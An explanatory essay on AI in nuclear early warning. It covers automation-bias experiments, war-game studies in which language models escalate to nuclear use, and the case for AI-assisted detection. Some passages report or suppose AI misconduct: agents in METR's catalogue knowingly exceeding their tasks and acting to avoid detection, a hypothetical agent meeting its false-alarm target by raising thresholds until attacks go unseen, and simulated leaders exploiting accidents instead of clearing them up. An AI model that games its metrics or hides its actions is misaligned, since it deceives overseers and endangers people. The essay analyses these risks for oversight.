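Even an officer with good reason to doubt the machine might not act on that doubt. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to an AI adviser, using a task similar to the work of SAGE's operators. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden airplanes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received an adviser's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

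People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They had a 25 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That is plausible, but the measure counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it is clearer evidence of reliance on AI than of bias.

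Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9 percent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following it and civilians about 18 percent.

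This is encouraging evidence that some groups resist bad advice better than others, but weaker evidence that training is the reason. The cadets were also better at the task (77 percent correct in practice, against 52 percent), although the statistical model allowed for this. They had volunteered, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct suggestions. The 1,592 civilian trials are also about as many as 702 people would produce if the researchers counted all the AI advice on the easier rounds, so the count seems to include advice that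 agreed with a person's first answer, which left nothing to reject. The paper's historical example of distrust, the *Vincennes*, doesn't fit well either, because Captain Rogers never saw the altitude that Aegis had measured.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was good. But the most important tests of a nuclear warning system are impossible, as Parnas argued about the missile shield, so people could trust an assurance of thorough testing more than they should.

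An excellent record could have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers at NORAD saw false or harmless signals every day, which gave them regular practice at rejecting them. If AI removed nearly all of those signals, the officers would get much less of that practice.

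### Systems that can reach their own monitors

The faulty chip of 1980 had no goal, so its errors did not depend on whether anyone was checking it. An AI agent works toward a goal, and a check can get in the way. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, scores cases by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent knowingly exceeded its task and acted to avoid detection, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

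A program that only labels radar tracks poses little risk of this kind because it can't change anything else. The risk comes with wider permissions. An agent told to reduce false alarms and allowed to adjust the warning thresholds could succeed by raising them until the system also missed small attacks. Its reports would accurately show fewer false alarms, so nobody on duty would see anything to question. The logs and raw sensor data would have to be kept where such an agent couldn't alter them.

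### Language models in a simulated crisis

The remaining premise is time, which can affect a model's recommendations as well as an officer's judgment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

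At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser nuclear option, but a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents, turned it into all-out war. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

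GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Reaching the deadline also ended the game, often in defeat, whereas a president who lets a deadline pass can still retaliate with submarines. Even so, anyone testing a model for use in a crisis would have to test it with deadlines, because a model that is cautious without them might not stay cautious under time pressure.

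The accidents are also relevant to false alarms. Only the player whose action had changed knew that it was an accident, much as Moscow could see American aircraft take off in 1979 but not why. The models sometimes planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead of clearing it up, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more willing to take risks.

Payne's results resemble earlier findings. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date. In each simulation, one model ran all eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 turns and could choose from 27 actions. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes from a peaceful start, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

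*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human players, which neither of the previous two studies did. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same situation. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

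The simulated teams were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. The simulated players showed little real disagreement in their discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as "a farcical harmony", so the discussions would have been of little use to a president who wanted to hear opposing views. Making the players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

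### What a simulation can show

Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use than Payne did. Each of their eight models chose it in less than 2 percent of answers about escalation, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Part of the gap comes from the way the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn, or about 31 choices a game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

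1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the gap probably comes from what the models were asked to do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, the leadership expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
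|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | All games |
| Touchent | A final move that wins without retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

Each of these figures reflects both the model and the particular question it was asked, so no single figure shows the model's real tendency to recommend a nuclear strike.

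Small changes in a prompt can also greatly affect a model's decisions. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when it was already winning. That rose to 93 percent when it was instructed to write out its reasoning in English, but was 37 percent when the instruction specified Japanese. The effect isn't universal, since five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition regardless of language. An engineer who set a Cold War warning threshold could at least calculate what a change would do, but it would be hard to guess in advance that the language of a model's reasoning mattered at all.

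A simulated crisis can show that a model is capable of recommending something dangerous and which conditions make that more likely, but not how often it would do so in a real crisis, where the facts are messier and people would be reading its advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that nuclear use will always depend on political decisions, so AI will never have the role that such studies give it. That is a good reason not to treat Payne's 95 percent as a forecast, but a weaker answer to Jensen and colleagues, who are concerned with the advice a leader hears before deciding.

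### The case for AI in warning

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* reports that a search in February 2025 found several hundred works since 2022 on AI in nuclear weapons systems, most of them negative. The case for using AI in these systems deserves more attention, because the old warning systems were not very good.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American defense analysts, argued in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could improve early warning and detection, as long as people did not surrender their judgment to it. One way is to combine weak signals. Suppose the prior chance of a missile is 1 in 10,000, and three sensors each pick up a faint trace that is ten times as likely when a missile is present as when none is. One trace raises the chance to 0.1 percent, too low to trigger an alert. All three together raise it to about 9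 percent, if the sensors' errors are independent. A system that applies a separate threshold to each sensor would miss this, while one that combines the traces first can alert someone.

The same method can reduce false alarms, since a strong signal on one sensor counts for less when other sensors should have detected something but didn't. Officers made that comparison in November 1979 and took almost six minutes to dismiss the warning. A program could make it in seconds. The program might not need to be a learned model, but a learned model might recognize combinations of signals that nobody had thought to write down.

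The minutes saved are useful only if people can use them to think. A government could also use faster warning to plan a faster launch, which would leave the president no better off. Scharre and Depp also suggested that AI could make retaliatory forces more likely to survive an attack, which avoids this problem. A president who is confident that they would survive has less reason to act on a warning, whether or not it is right.

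So far, this debate is mostly about the future. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as protecting command networks against cyberattacks. The Pentagon was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used it for the first two in the war against Iran.

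Those other uses could still affect nuclear command, because officers bring habits from one post to the next. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army unit that used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The older cell needed more than 2,000 people and the new one needed 20, which leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that the risks countries accept will depend on their beliefs about AI progress as well as on the progress itself. A government that expects a rival to have better AI soon might adopt its own before it has finished testing it.

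### Where the comparison fails

The Cold War record may make human oversight of AI look easier than it is, partly because the old machines changed slowly. Petrov distrusted Oko because he had worked on its software and knew its weaknesses. Companies now replace their AI models within months, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the versions they tested. An officer who had learned how one version tends to fail might have to learn this again for the next.

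In other respects the record makes the problem look harder than it is. Researchers can put a model through the same scenario many times with no memory of earlier runs, which NORAD could not do with its officers after the November 9 false alarm. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers this way. Repeated testing can't reproduce a real attack, but it can reveal instability that nobody would have found in a warning center with two serious alarms a year.

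The difference is even greater outside weapons, where most delegation to AI takes place. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop and gets one in 200 wrong. After 10,000 refunds, the shop has about 50 errors to study and can reverse most of them. The manager can measure the error rate, change the agent's instructions and see whether the rate falls. For work like this, the nuclear rule that a person should approve every important step may be needlessly strict. Checking a sample might catch nearly as much at far lower cost.

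People learn from frequent errors only about the kinds they notice. In METR's catalogue, the five agents that could have fooled a careful user are more worrying than the clumsy ones, because similar cases may have gone unrecorded. A manager whose shop has processed 10,000 refunds also knows very little about a one-in-a-million failure, such as an agent emptying the company's bank account. For that kind of failure, the manager is in much the same position as NORAD's commander was, and would benefit from keeping a separate record of the balance and limiting what the agent can spend.
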